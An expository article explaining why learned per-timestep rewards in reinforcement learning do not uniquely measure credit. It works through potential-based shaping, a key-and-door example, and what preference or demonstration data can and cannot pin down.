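# Why per-timestep learned rewards are not unique measures of credit

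## What is a learned per-step reward, and why read credit from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical feedback. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and training makes behaviour that collects more reward more likely. Sometimes the reward is easy to write down. For example, a chess program can get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody has a good formula for folding a shirt well or answering a question helpfully, so for tasks like these researchers train a second model to produce the reward, using human judgements of behaviour or demonstrations by people who can do the task. This second model is called a learned reward function.

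Learned reward functions for robots and games usually produce a dense reward, which gives a number to every timestep instead of one number at the end. People plot these numbers over a run (with language models, they highlight the highest-scoring words) and treat the peaks as the moments that made the behaviour good. They are reading each number as the step's credit, meaning how much the step contributed to the outcome. But many different sequences of per-step numbers can fit the same human judgements equally well and favour the same best behaviour, so it is unclear why any one of them should be taken as the measure of credit.

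### A decision problem with a key and a door

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities for the next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still affects the future. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, after which no further reward arrives.

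The key-and-door example is about the smallest such process in which the problem of credit shows up. It has three steps:

1. At the start, the agent takes a key or ignores it.
2. In the corridor, the agent has no choice and walks on.
3. At the door, the agent tries to open it or walks away, and the episode ends.

Opening the door with the key earns a reward of 10. Everything else earns 0, including trying the door without the key. The discount factor γ is 1, so a late reward counts in full. The state includes the agent's location and whether it holds the key. If the state left out the key, the process would not be Markov, because the result of trying the door depends on whether the agent has it. Of the four possible runs, one succeeds, with rewards (0, 0, 10), and the other three earn (0, 0, 0).

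Researchers have used larger versions of this task for years to test how well agents learn from delayed reward. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced three-phase tasks in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). In these tasks, an early act earns no immediate reward but determines whether the agent can collect a distant one, and a long phase in between offers distracting rewards. In the version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent has 15 steps to find a key, spends 90 steps collecting apples, and then gets a reward of 10 for opening a door. *Decision Transformer* (2021) replaced the apples with an empty room, which makes its version the closest match to the corridor here. *Look Back* (2026) tests its method on a linear key-to-door task with random rewards between the key and the door. The corridor omits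 distracting rewards, which make the task hard to learn, because the question here is what the per-step numbers mean, and that question remains even when nothing is random and the whole process is known.

### Return, value and advantage

Four quantities come up repeatedly. In the notation used here, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is an expected value, meaning an average over whatever is random.

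- The return is the total reward of an episode: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- The value of a state s is the expected return from there on: V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow the policy].
- The action value is the same with the first action fixed: Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow the policy].
- The advantage is the difference between the two: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The last three depend on a policy, which has to be stated each time. Call it the comparison policy. Suppose, for the key-and-door example, that it flips a fair coin at both choices. The calculation runs backwards from the door. An agent at the door with the key opens it half the time, so that state is worth 5. The corridor with the key is also worth 5, since nothing happens there except the walk to the door. Without the key, every state is worth 0. The start is therefore worth 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. On the successful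 run the numbers come out like this:

| | Take the key | Walk the corridor | Open the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| V of the state before the step | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q of the action | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Advantage | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

The reward row has one non-zero entry, while the advantage row has two, because taking the key doubled the expected return from 2.5 to 5.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

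In the example the reward is known. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to learn a reward for simulated robots and Atari games from people who only compared behaviours. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. Answers took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips nearly as fast as individual states, and that the clips were significantly more helpful.

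The link between these choices and a reward function is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is common to write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), so that scores can be any number. Dividing through by exp(rᵢ) then leaves a logistic function of the difference in scores. For two clips of behaviour, the score is the sum of the model's per-step rewards over the clip:

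P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sum₁ − sum₂)))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, call this sum the clip's partial return because it ignores what happens after the clip ends. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives about 88%, and a lead of 10 gives more than 99.99%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still gives the same formula as the standard framework.

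This formula uses only the sum of each run's per-step numbers. Suppose a person prefers the successful key-and-door run to one in which the agent ignored the key, and the model outputs zero at every step of the second run. Models that output (0, 0, 10), (10, 0, 0) or (3, 4, 3) on the successful run all fit this judgement very well. They predict the same probability and have the same training loss on this comparison, and the data doesn't favor any of them because no one labelled individual steps. Potential-based shaping can move reward between steps in this way for every run at once.

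Christiano and colleagues knew that their data did not fully determine the rewards. They did not discount rewards within a clip, which they note could be read as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen in it. They also normalized the learned rewards to an average of zero because "the position of the rewards is underdetermined by our learning problem". "Position" here seems to mean the zero point of the reward scale, not a place in time, because adding the same constant to every step of two equally long clips leaves the difference between their sums unchanged. Verma and Metcalf (2024) make the problem with timing explicit in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. They argue that when labels are scarce, the choice among reward functions that fit them becomes arbitrary, and training can settle on one that gets the returns right but distributes them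 wrongly within the behaviour.

One comparison is much weaker evidence than a whole dataset. If people compare clips that start and stop in many different places, the summed rewards constrain one another, which leaves less freedom in the per-step values. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out a mismatch between fitting the reward model to comparisons of whole trajectories and using it to train an agent. The agent receives a reward at each step, and anyone looking at a plot of the rewards also sees them step by step.

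Some recent reward models do have labels for individual steps. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for robots on more than a million trajectories, using both comparisons and a target for each video frame of an expert demonstration. The target at frame t out of T is t/T, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. This rule sets the numbers by convention, without anyone judging the frames. For the successful key-and-door run, it gives ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so progress rises as much during the walk down the corridor, where the agent had no choice, as when the agent takes the key.

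### Reward, value and credit

A progress score of this kind is closer to a value than to a reward. It measures how far along the task is, and the reward for a step would be the change in the score. The two are easy to mix up, particularly in plots. *TimeRewarder* (2025) compares four methods on the same robot runs in a single figure. Two of the curves show cumulative progress, which the paper calls values, and the other two show stepwise rewards. A flat line at a high level in a reward curve means the agent is earning reward steadily, whereas in a value curve it means the agent is gaining nothing and the height reflects something it did earlier. The corridor in the key-and-door example, for instance, has a value of 5 because the agent already has the key.

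Pignatelli and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. He had in mind programs that play games such as chess and checkers. The result of a game is known only at the end, but a win depends on a vast number of decisions inside the program. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this worked only in special cases where the decisions are nearly independent, unlike taking a key and opening a door.

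After more than sixty years, the field still has only an informal idea of credit, with no agreed definition. Pignatelli and colleagues tabulate nine measures in common use, including the action value and the advantage, and conclude that the line between credit and other quantities remains unclear. One of their examples shows that an action can have a high value without deserving credit. In it, the first action alone decides whether the agent will reach the goal. After a correct first move, every later action has a high action value because success is already certain, but none of them contributes to that success, since any alternative would have done as well.

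Reward can also differ from credit. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) describes two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favourite numbers. One wins a million dollars, but the two choices were equally good in expectation, and the difference was luck. The paper uses the advantage to measure the part of a return that an agent's actions caused. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) instead bases credit on necessity. If every action in a sequence was strictly necessary for the outcome, all of them should get equal credit. Taking the key and opening the door were both necessary, so they would get equal credit by this standard. In the table, however, opening the door has the larger advantage, 5 to 2.5, and the larger reward, 10 to 0.

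### Why people look at reward over time

The practical reason to read credit from a reward plot is that a learned reward may fail to capture what its users want. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, argue that people need to find this out before deployment. They could train an agent on the reward and watch it, but this can be very expensive, and if the agent behaves badly, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. Jenner and Gleave therefore look at the reward directly. In a small grid world, they can draw the reward of every possible transition. A continuous control task has infinitely many transitions, so they plot the reward over time along expert runs.

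Similar plots are common in robotics. *SARM2* (2026) shows predicted progress beside key video frames and reports that the curve drops sharply at catastrophic failures. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) marks events such as a dropped block and treats the fall in the curve as detection of the mistake. This seems reasonable as a check for gross errors, since a progress score that climbs while the robot drops the block is plainly wrong. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) goes further. It trains a model on human preferences to output a reward and an importance weight for each step, and concludes from the two that the model captures the "critical events" in a behaviour.

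Whether that further step is justified depends on how the signal was learned. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) fit a model that predicts each reward as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier state in the episode. They test it on a chain of states where the agent gets a reward at the end only if it visited a trigger state. The learned contribution spikes at the trigger state and stays close to zero elsewhere. There is a reason to read this spike as credit, because the model was trained to predict later rewards from earlier states. A reward model fitted to comparisons of summed rewards is not trained to do this, though a plot of its output can look much the same.

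In the key-and-door example, the rewards on the successful run are (0, 0, 10), so a plot would show two flat steps and a spike at the door. But the agent would have earned nothing at the door if it had ignored the key, so an earlier step mattered too, even though its reward was 0.

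## How can reward move between timesteps without changing the best behaviour?

In the key-and-door example, a designer can use potential-based shaping to move the reward spike from the door to the step where the agent takes the key, or to the corridor, without changing the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the theory in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because extra rewards, added to help agents learn from rare or late ones, sometimes changed what the agents learned to do.

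The best-known example of added rewards changing the best behaviour is from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of states, where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, one move forward and one move back give a total of 1 (−1 + 3 − 1), so without a discount the agent does best by moving back and forth for ever. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes this, because the round trip then totals −2, as it did originally. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the general requirement for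 undiscounted tasks, which is that the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero.

### Definition and proof

A potential, written Φ, is any function that assigns a number to each state, with zero at terminal states. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward R for going from state s to state s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

One way to picture this is as a loan. The agent receives the potential of a state when it arrives there and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole episode the loans cancel. For an episode of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the extra rewards, each with its proper discount, are

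[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. The sum telescopes in this way for episodes of any length. Since s₃ is terminal, its potential is zero, and the return of the episode changes by −Φ(s₀).

Because the agent does not choose its starting state, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ over the starting states (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). The ranking of policies and the differences between their expected returns therefore stay the same. By the same cancellation, shaping changes the remaining return from any later state s by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next, so the best action in each state also stays the same.

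*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) reaches this result by counting visits to states instead of following a single episode. Under any policy, the agent leaves a non-terminal state as often as it enters it (with starts counted as entries and later visits discounted). The potential of each state therefore cancels across all visits, leaving a constant that does not depend on the policy.

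### Other versions of the same run

In the key-and-door example γ is 1, so the shaping reward for a step is just the potential after it minus the potential before it. Let the potential be zero at the start and in every state without the key. That leaves two numbers to choose, the potentials of the corridor and of the door when the agent has the key:

| Φ, corridor with key | Φ, door with key | Take key, walk, open door | Take key, walk, walk away |
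|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, −10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, −10 |
| −20 | 10 | −20, 30, 0 | −20, 30, −10 |

With potentials −20 and 10, the rewards in the successful run are 0 + (−20) − 0 = −20 for taking the key, 0 + 10 − (−20) = 30 for the corridor, and 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 for opening the door. They total 10, as in every version, and the failing run always totals 0. The rewards in the two runs without the key stay at (0, 0, 0).

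Someone who treated these rewards as measures of credit would reach four incompatible conclusions. With (0, 10, 0), all the reward falls on the corridor, where the agent had no choice. With (−20, 30, 0), taking the key looks like a serious mistake. An agent trained to maximise the return still takes the key, because −20 + 30 + 0 = 10, which is more than the 0 it gets by ignoring the key.

When the agent takes the key, nothing has yet happened to distinguish the run that will succeed from the run that will fail, so the agent receives the reward of 10 for that step in both. Some later step in the failing run has to cancel that 10, which is why walking away has a reward of −10.

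More generally, for any three numbers a, b and c that add up to 10, the potentials a and a + b turn the successful run into (a, b, c). The potentials 3 and 7 produce the (3, 4, 3) from the previous section. If the starting state has a potential too, even the total can change. With a potential of 10 at the start, in the corridor with the key and at the door with the key, the successful run becomes (0, 0, 0), a flat plot. Ignoring the key now gives a reward of −10 immediately, and taking it and then walking away also gives −10, so success still earns 10 more than failure.

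### The same run with a discount

With a discount, a reward moved to an earlier step must also be made smaller to keep the return the same. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return, so the equivalent reward is 9 at the second step and 8.1 at the first. A potential of 9 in the corridor with the key and 10 at the door with the key produces the rewards (8.1, 0, 0). Taking the key then gives a reward of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the corridor gives 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and opening the door gives 10 − 10 = 0.

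The failing run becomes (8.1, 0, −10). These rewards sum to −1.9, but the discounted return is still 8.1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. So in a discounted task, the undiscounted total of a reward plot can differ between equivalent versions even when the return does not.

Parr notes that people sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping formula and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This can change the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the two states with the key each have a potential of −50. Without the discount in the formula, the rewards in the successful run become (−50, 0, 60), and the return is −50 + 0.81 × 60 = −1.4. The agent would now do better to ignore the key.

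### What the 1999 theorem does and does not rule out

The proof above establishes one half of a theorem by Ng and colleagues, that shaping is safe. The other half addresses whether any other extra reward is safe. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reprints the theorem in full. The theorem involves a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor and an extra reward F that may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

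- *Sufficiency.* If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it. This holds for any transition probabilities and any original reward.
- *Necessity.* If F does not have this form, there exist some transition probabilities and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it.

For undiscounted tasks, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward.

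The necessity half guarantees only that a bad case exists somewhere, not that every other extra reward does damage in the task at hand. Suppose a designer adds 1 for opening the door with the key. This reward is not potential-based, because opening the door and walking away both lead from the same state to the end of the episode, and a potential would have to give both the same extra reward. Yet it is harmless in the key-and-door example, since it only adds reward to what was already the best behaviour. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that other transformations may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Potential-based shaping is the only form guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics or the original reward.

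*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to games with several players. Its proof of necessity, modelled on the original, shows how to build a case where an F that is not potential-based changes the best action. From a starting state, one action leads straight to the end and another leads there through an intermediate state. A potential-based F would add the same discounted total, −Φ(start), to both routes. Suppose that F instead adds 0 to the direct route and 4 to the detour, and that the original reward is 2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. Without F, the direct route is better, with a total of 2 against 0. With F, the detour is better, with 4 against 2. Whatever the gap between the amounts F adds to the two routes, an original reward of half that gap on the route where F adds less is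 enough for F to flip the choice.

The theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed while the agent learns, but many current systems revise their rewards during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews how much of the guarantee still holds in that case. Researchers have extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but there is much less theory on how changing rewards interact with the learned value estimates and stored experience these systems rely on.

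### Shaping as a gradient

Assuming that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics is extreme. A designer working on a grid world usually knows that the agent can move only to neighbouring squares, even without knowing where the walls are. The bad cases behind the original theorem can include dynamics in which the agent jumps across the grid, so partial knowledge might seem to allow other safe rewards.

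Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that partial knowledge of the transitions often allows no safe additions to the reward beyond potential shaping. They represent this knowledge as a graph of the transitions that might be possible. An addition is safe if it preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and all transition probabilities that fit the graph. Only shaping with a bounded potential is safe when the discount factor is below 1 and the graph meets one condition: wherever the agent might move from one state to either of two others, different actions can lead to each. The key-and-door graph meets this condition, because taking and ignoring the key lead to different corridor states. Adding 1 to the reward for opening the door is not safe, because it can change the best behaviour under original rewards that make walking away slightly better. Someone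 who knows the transition probabilities exactly has further options, such as moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action.

The word "potential" comes from physics, and Jenner and colleagues make the connection precise. The energy needed to carry a stone up a hill against gravity depends only on the heights at the bottom and the top, so it is the same for a steep path and a winding one. Physicists call a force with this property conservative, and describe it as the gradient, or slope, of a potential. In a decision process, Φ corresponds to height, and the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) corresponds to the slope of a single step, with the discount included. The return corresponds to the line integral, which adds up the slope along a path. The telescoping proof corresponds to the fact that this sum equals the difference in height between the path's ends.

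Conversely, if an extra reward gives the same return on every endless run from the same state, it must come from a bounded potential. Skalse and colleagues prove a closely related result: if the returns of two reward functions differ by the same constant on every possible run from the start, the reward functions differ by shaping, except on transitions the agent can never reach. For any reachable state and a fixed path to it, all continuations share the same past. Since the difference in total return is constant, the difference in return from that state onwards cannot depend on the continuation. It depends only on the state, so it is a potential.

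In the key-and-door example, this lets us recover the potential from the rewards. When the agent enters the corridor with the key on the successful run, the original reward has 10 still to come and the version (10, 0, 0) has 0, so the potential there is the difference, 10. Shaping therefore covers every way of moving reward between reachable steps that preserves the returns of all runs.

### Where the episode stops

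The proof relied on the potential being zero at the end of the episode. Otherwise, the term γᵀΦ(s_T), where T is the number of steps, stays in the return, and the final state depends on the agent's actions. Grześ gives an example with two goals, the first with a reward of 0 and the second with a reward of 100. Suppose the first goal has a potential of 1,000, the second has a potential of 10, and the state just before them has a potential of 0. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first goal gives the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

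In earlier work Grześ had suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final transition. That does not solve the problem, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state before the last one. The potential itself has to be zero at the end. (In an undiscounted task it is enough for all terminal states to share the same potential, since every completed episode then gains the same constant.)

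The original theory did not need this condition in discounted tasks because it assumed that shaping never stops. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the guarantee as one for tasks that go on for ever or have an absorbing state, where time formally continues. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1,000, every further step in the absorbing state gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100. The discounted sum of these rewards is −1,000, which cancels what the state's potential added to the shaping reward on entry. But training software normally stops the episode when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent never receives these negative rewards.

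A time limit causes the same problem in any state where it ends a run. Suppose the key-and-door task stopped after one step. Under the original reward, both choices would earn 0. With the potentials from the table, taking the key would earn 10, 0 or −20 depending on the version, so it could be better than, as good as or worse than the other choice. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, while keeping its usual value when another run passes through that state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the same correction as a potential that depends on time and drops to zero at the last step.

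This restores the returns, but it can make a plot of the rewards misleading. If the time limit falls after the corridor, the version that gives a reward of 10 for taking the key becomes (10, −10). The −10 makes the walk down the corridor look very harmful, although the episode only ran out of time. Clips cut from the middle of an episode have a related problem, because shaping changes their sums by an amount that depends on where they end.

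### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change the shape of a reward plot. In the key-and-door example, it doesn't change the best behaviour either, because every run has three steps and so gains the same total. The change is also a case of shaping. Giving each state a potential equal to minus the number of steps left (−3 at the start, −2 in the corridor, −1 at the door and 0 at the end) adds 1 to every step.

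Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best behaviour if the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. Suppose the agent can also leave at the start, which ends the episode after one step with a reward of 0. Adding −6 to every step lowers the total reward for the successful three-step run from 10 to −8, and for leaving from 0 to −6, so the agent should leave. A positive constant favours longer episodes. If the agent can wait in the corridor as long as it likes and each step adds an extra 1, it always gains by waiting one more step before it opens the door.

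In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour. Jenner and colleagues show that if shaping adds c to the reward for a step from a state back to itself, that state's potential must be c/(γ − 1). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −10, and giving every state that potential adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to each step. This fails when episodes end, because the terminal state needs a potential of 0 rather than −10.

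Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine the constant in a learned reward, because adding the same amount to every timestep changes both clips' totals equally. If the agent can affect when an episode ends, a convention for setting that constant, such as Christiano and colleagues' average reward of zero, can determine whether the agent ends the episode quickly or prolongs it.

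## How much does the training data settle?

People who train a reward function can't see the true one, only judgements, scores or demonstrations. The kind of data they have determines which versions of the key-and-door reward they can rule out. For the most common kinds, Skalse and colleagues list the changes to the reward that would leave the data exactly the same, even if the data were unlimited. No learning algorithm can tell apart reward functions that produce the same data.

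This freedom does not matter to someone who only needs the best policy, as long as all the remaining reward functions have the same best policies. But reading credit from a plot relies on the per-step rewards themselves, so any freedom in the plotted rewards, other than a change of scale, can change the reading.

### Changes other than shaping

Shaping is only one of the changes that data can fail to detect. The others are:

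- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so (0, 0, 10) can become (0, 0, 30).
- *S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible next states of one action while keeping the action's expected reward. Suppose the door sticks half the time, and an agent with the key earns 20 if it opens and 0 if it sticks. Trying the door is worth 10 on average. Rewards of −20 for opening and 40 for sticking also average 10.
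- *Optimality-preserving transformations* allow any new rewards that keep the same best actions in every state. For example, the agent could get 1 for taking the key, 1 for opening the door with it and 0 for everything else.
- *Masking* lets the rewards of some set of transitions take any value. The set may contain impossible transitions, such as a jump from the start to the door, or unreachable ones, such as opening the door while holding two keys when there is only one key to find.

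The formal definition of an optimality-preserving transformation requires a function Ψ that can serve as the new optimal value. For every state and action, the expected new reward plus γΨ(next state) must equal Ψ(state) if the action was optimal before, and must be less than Ψ(state) if it was not. In the example, Ψ is 2 at the start, 1 in the corridor and at the door with the key, and 0 elsewhere. Taking the key gives 1 + 1 = 2, as required, and ignoring it gives 0. Shaping, scaling and S′-redistribution are special cases of these transformations, but they could not have produced this version, because taking the key and then walking away now earns 1, more than never taking it, whereas the two used to earn the same.

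### What each kind of data leaves open

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results. Its last column shows whether the data would rule out (10, 0, 0) if the true rewards on the successful run were (0, 0, 10). A noisy judge follows the logistic formula for comparisons exactly, and a noiseless judge always picks the higher return.

| Data | What remains free | Rules out (10, 0, 0)? |
|---|---|---|
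| Exact return of every episode | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start; unreachable transitions | No |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; unreachable transitions | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; positive scaling; unreachable transitions; in some processes more | No |
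| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Impossible transitions; positive scaling; in some processes, any change that keeps zero rewards at zero and single steps in the same order | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Shaping with any potential; S′-redistribution; unreachable transitions | No |
| Optimal demonstrations | Any optimality-preserving transformation | No |

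Shaping changes each episode's return by −Φ(start), so it can't be detected by comparing whole episodes if the potential is the same at every starting state. If people only compare episodes from the same starting state, as with two answers to one prompt, the potential can also differ between starting states. Exact returns narrow the possibilities slightly further by ruling out the flat version (0, 0, 0), whose successful run totals 0 instead of 10.

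Under the logistic formula, a judge who makes mistakes provides more information than one who doesn't. The rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between two returns, so the gap can be inferred from the rate. A noiseless judge reveals only the order of the returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* where the order is not enough to identify the best action. An agent can play safe for 0 or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases a noiseless judge ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the rankings don't show which action is best.

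Demonstrations record which actions a demonstrator chose. A noisily rational demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the advantage under optimal play and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. In the key-and-door example, taking the key is worth 10 more than ignoring it, so with β = 0.2 the demonstrator takes it about 88% of the time. Shaping lowers the value of both actions by Φ(start), so the difference between them and the demonstrator's choice probabilities stay the same.

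An optimal demonstrator shows only which actions are best. The result in the table also assumes that the demonstrations cover every state and include every optimal action. If some optimal actions might be missing, even a reward of zero everywhere fits the data, because it makes every action optimal. If the demonstrations all begin at the start state, they never enter the corridor without the key, so the rewards there can take any values that don't make ignoring the key worthwhile.

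Economists have studied the same identification problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, where they try to infer payoffs from decisions observed over time. Skalse and colleagues cite this work from John Rust's 1994 survey onwards, including a 2005 article by Aguirregabiria on what can be inferred from past choices about behaviour under an untried policy. Their own setting is simpler because they assume the workings of the task are known. They also borrow an approach from the econometricians Charles Manski and Elie Tamer, who describe what remains undetermined under stated assumptions. Researchers in reward learning had more commonly added assumptions until only one reward function was left.

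### The case for a unique reward

Comparisons of clips provide the best argument that per-step rewards can be unique. Shaping changes the sum of a clip's rewards by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the clip's first state and sₙ its last. Short clips like those of Christiano and colleagues usually stop before the end of the episode, so the potential of the last state needn't be zero. If the clips contain only the choice at the start and the true rewards are (0, 0, 10), taking the key and ignoring it both give 0, and a noisy judge picks each half the time. If the true rewards are (10, 0, 0), the judge prefers taking the key more than 99.99% of the time.

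The proof uses such comparisons to measure each reward directly. It compares a one-step clip with a clip of length zero, which consists of a single state and has a sum of 0. If the judge prefers the one-step clip with probability P, the reward for the step is

R = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

where β now sets how sharply the judge responds to differences (it is 1 in the formula from Christiano and colleagues). With β = 1, a probability of 50% gives a reward of 0, and 88% gives about 2. Repeating this for every possible transition recovers the whole reward function, including its zero point. If the assumptions hold, someone who proposes (10, 0, 0) is simply wrong about this judge, and it is no defence that the version has the same best policy.

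This result does limit the non-uniqueness argument, but it recovers the judge's rewards, which in this example means 0 for taking the key. It also depends on unlimited data, an exact model of the judge's mistakes, clips of different lengths, and people who judge a clip by its partial return.

### Finite data, noise and clip length

Nobody has the exact preference probability for every pair of clips. In the human study by Knox and colleagues, people gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs, or about one and a half answers per pair. Large gaps between clips are especially hard to measure because contrary answers are so rare. Under the logistic formula, a gap of 10 produces one in about 22,000 answers, and a gap of 12 produces one in about 163,000. A reward model with few parameters, such as the six-feature reward Knox and colleagues used, needs less data because each answer constrains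 many steps at once. But the learned reward is then unique partly because of the form the designer chose for the model.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If people prefer one clip 94% of the time, the plain logistic formula gives a reward gap of about 2.8, but the formula with random answers gives about 4.5. Any error in the assumed noise therefore causes an error in the learned rewards. Knox and colleagues found that adding a fixed rate of random answers did not improve predictions on their data, but this is weak evidence about other groups of people or other tasks.

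The length of the clips matters too. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, but the key-and-door example shows that comparisons can then miss a change in the rewards that alters the agent's best behavior. Suppose people compare only two-step clips. We add 20 to the reward for walking the corridor with the key, and subtract 20 from the rewards for taking the key and for both actions at the door with the key. Every two-step clip with the key contains one increase and one decrease, so its sum stays the same and the comparisons can't reveal the change. But the successful run is now (−20, 20, −10), with a total of −10, so the agent does better by ignoring the key. One-step clips would reveal the change. So would two-step clips that continue past the end of the episode with an extra step worth 0, because the sum of a clip starting at the door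 would then be just the reward for the action there.

If people compare both one-step and longer clips, but the two clips in each pair are always the same length, the only thing left undetermined is a constant added to every step's reward. As in the previous section, that constant still matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Knox and colleagues had this problem with their first round of human data, in which both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. Every policy they trained under the partial return model did worse than acting at random. They then collected more pairs, including some in which the two episodes ended at different times.

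### Partial return or regret?

The remaining assumption is that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues doubt this and give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape brings a small penalty, while the penalty for the crash would come only after the first clip ends. Most people would presumably still prefer the second clip.

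Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of optimal ones. For each step it takes V(s) − Q(s, a), with optimal play as the comparison policy, and it adds these shortfalls up. When nothing is random, the values in the middle cancel, leaving

regret = V(first state) − [partial return + V(last state)]

The logistic formula stays the same, but negative regret replaces partial return. In the key-and-door example, the optimal return from the start is 10. Taking the key has a regret of 0, and ignoring it has a regret of 10. Someone who judges by regret therefore almost always prefers the clip in which the agent takes the key, while someone who judges by partial return has no preference.

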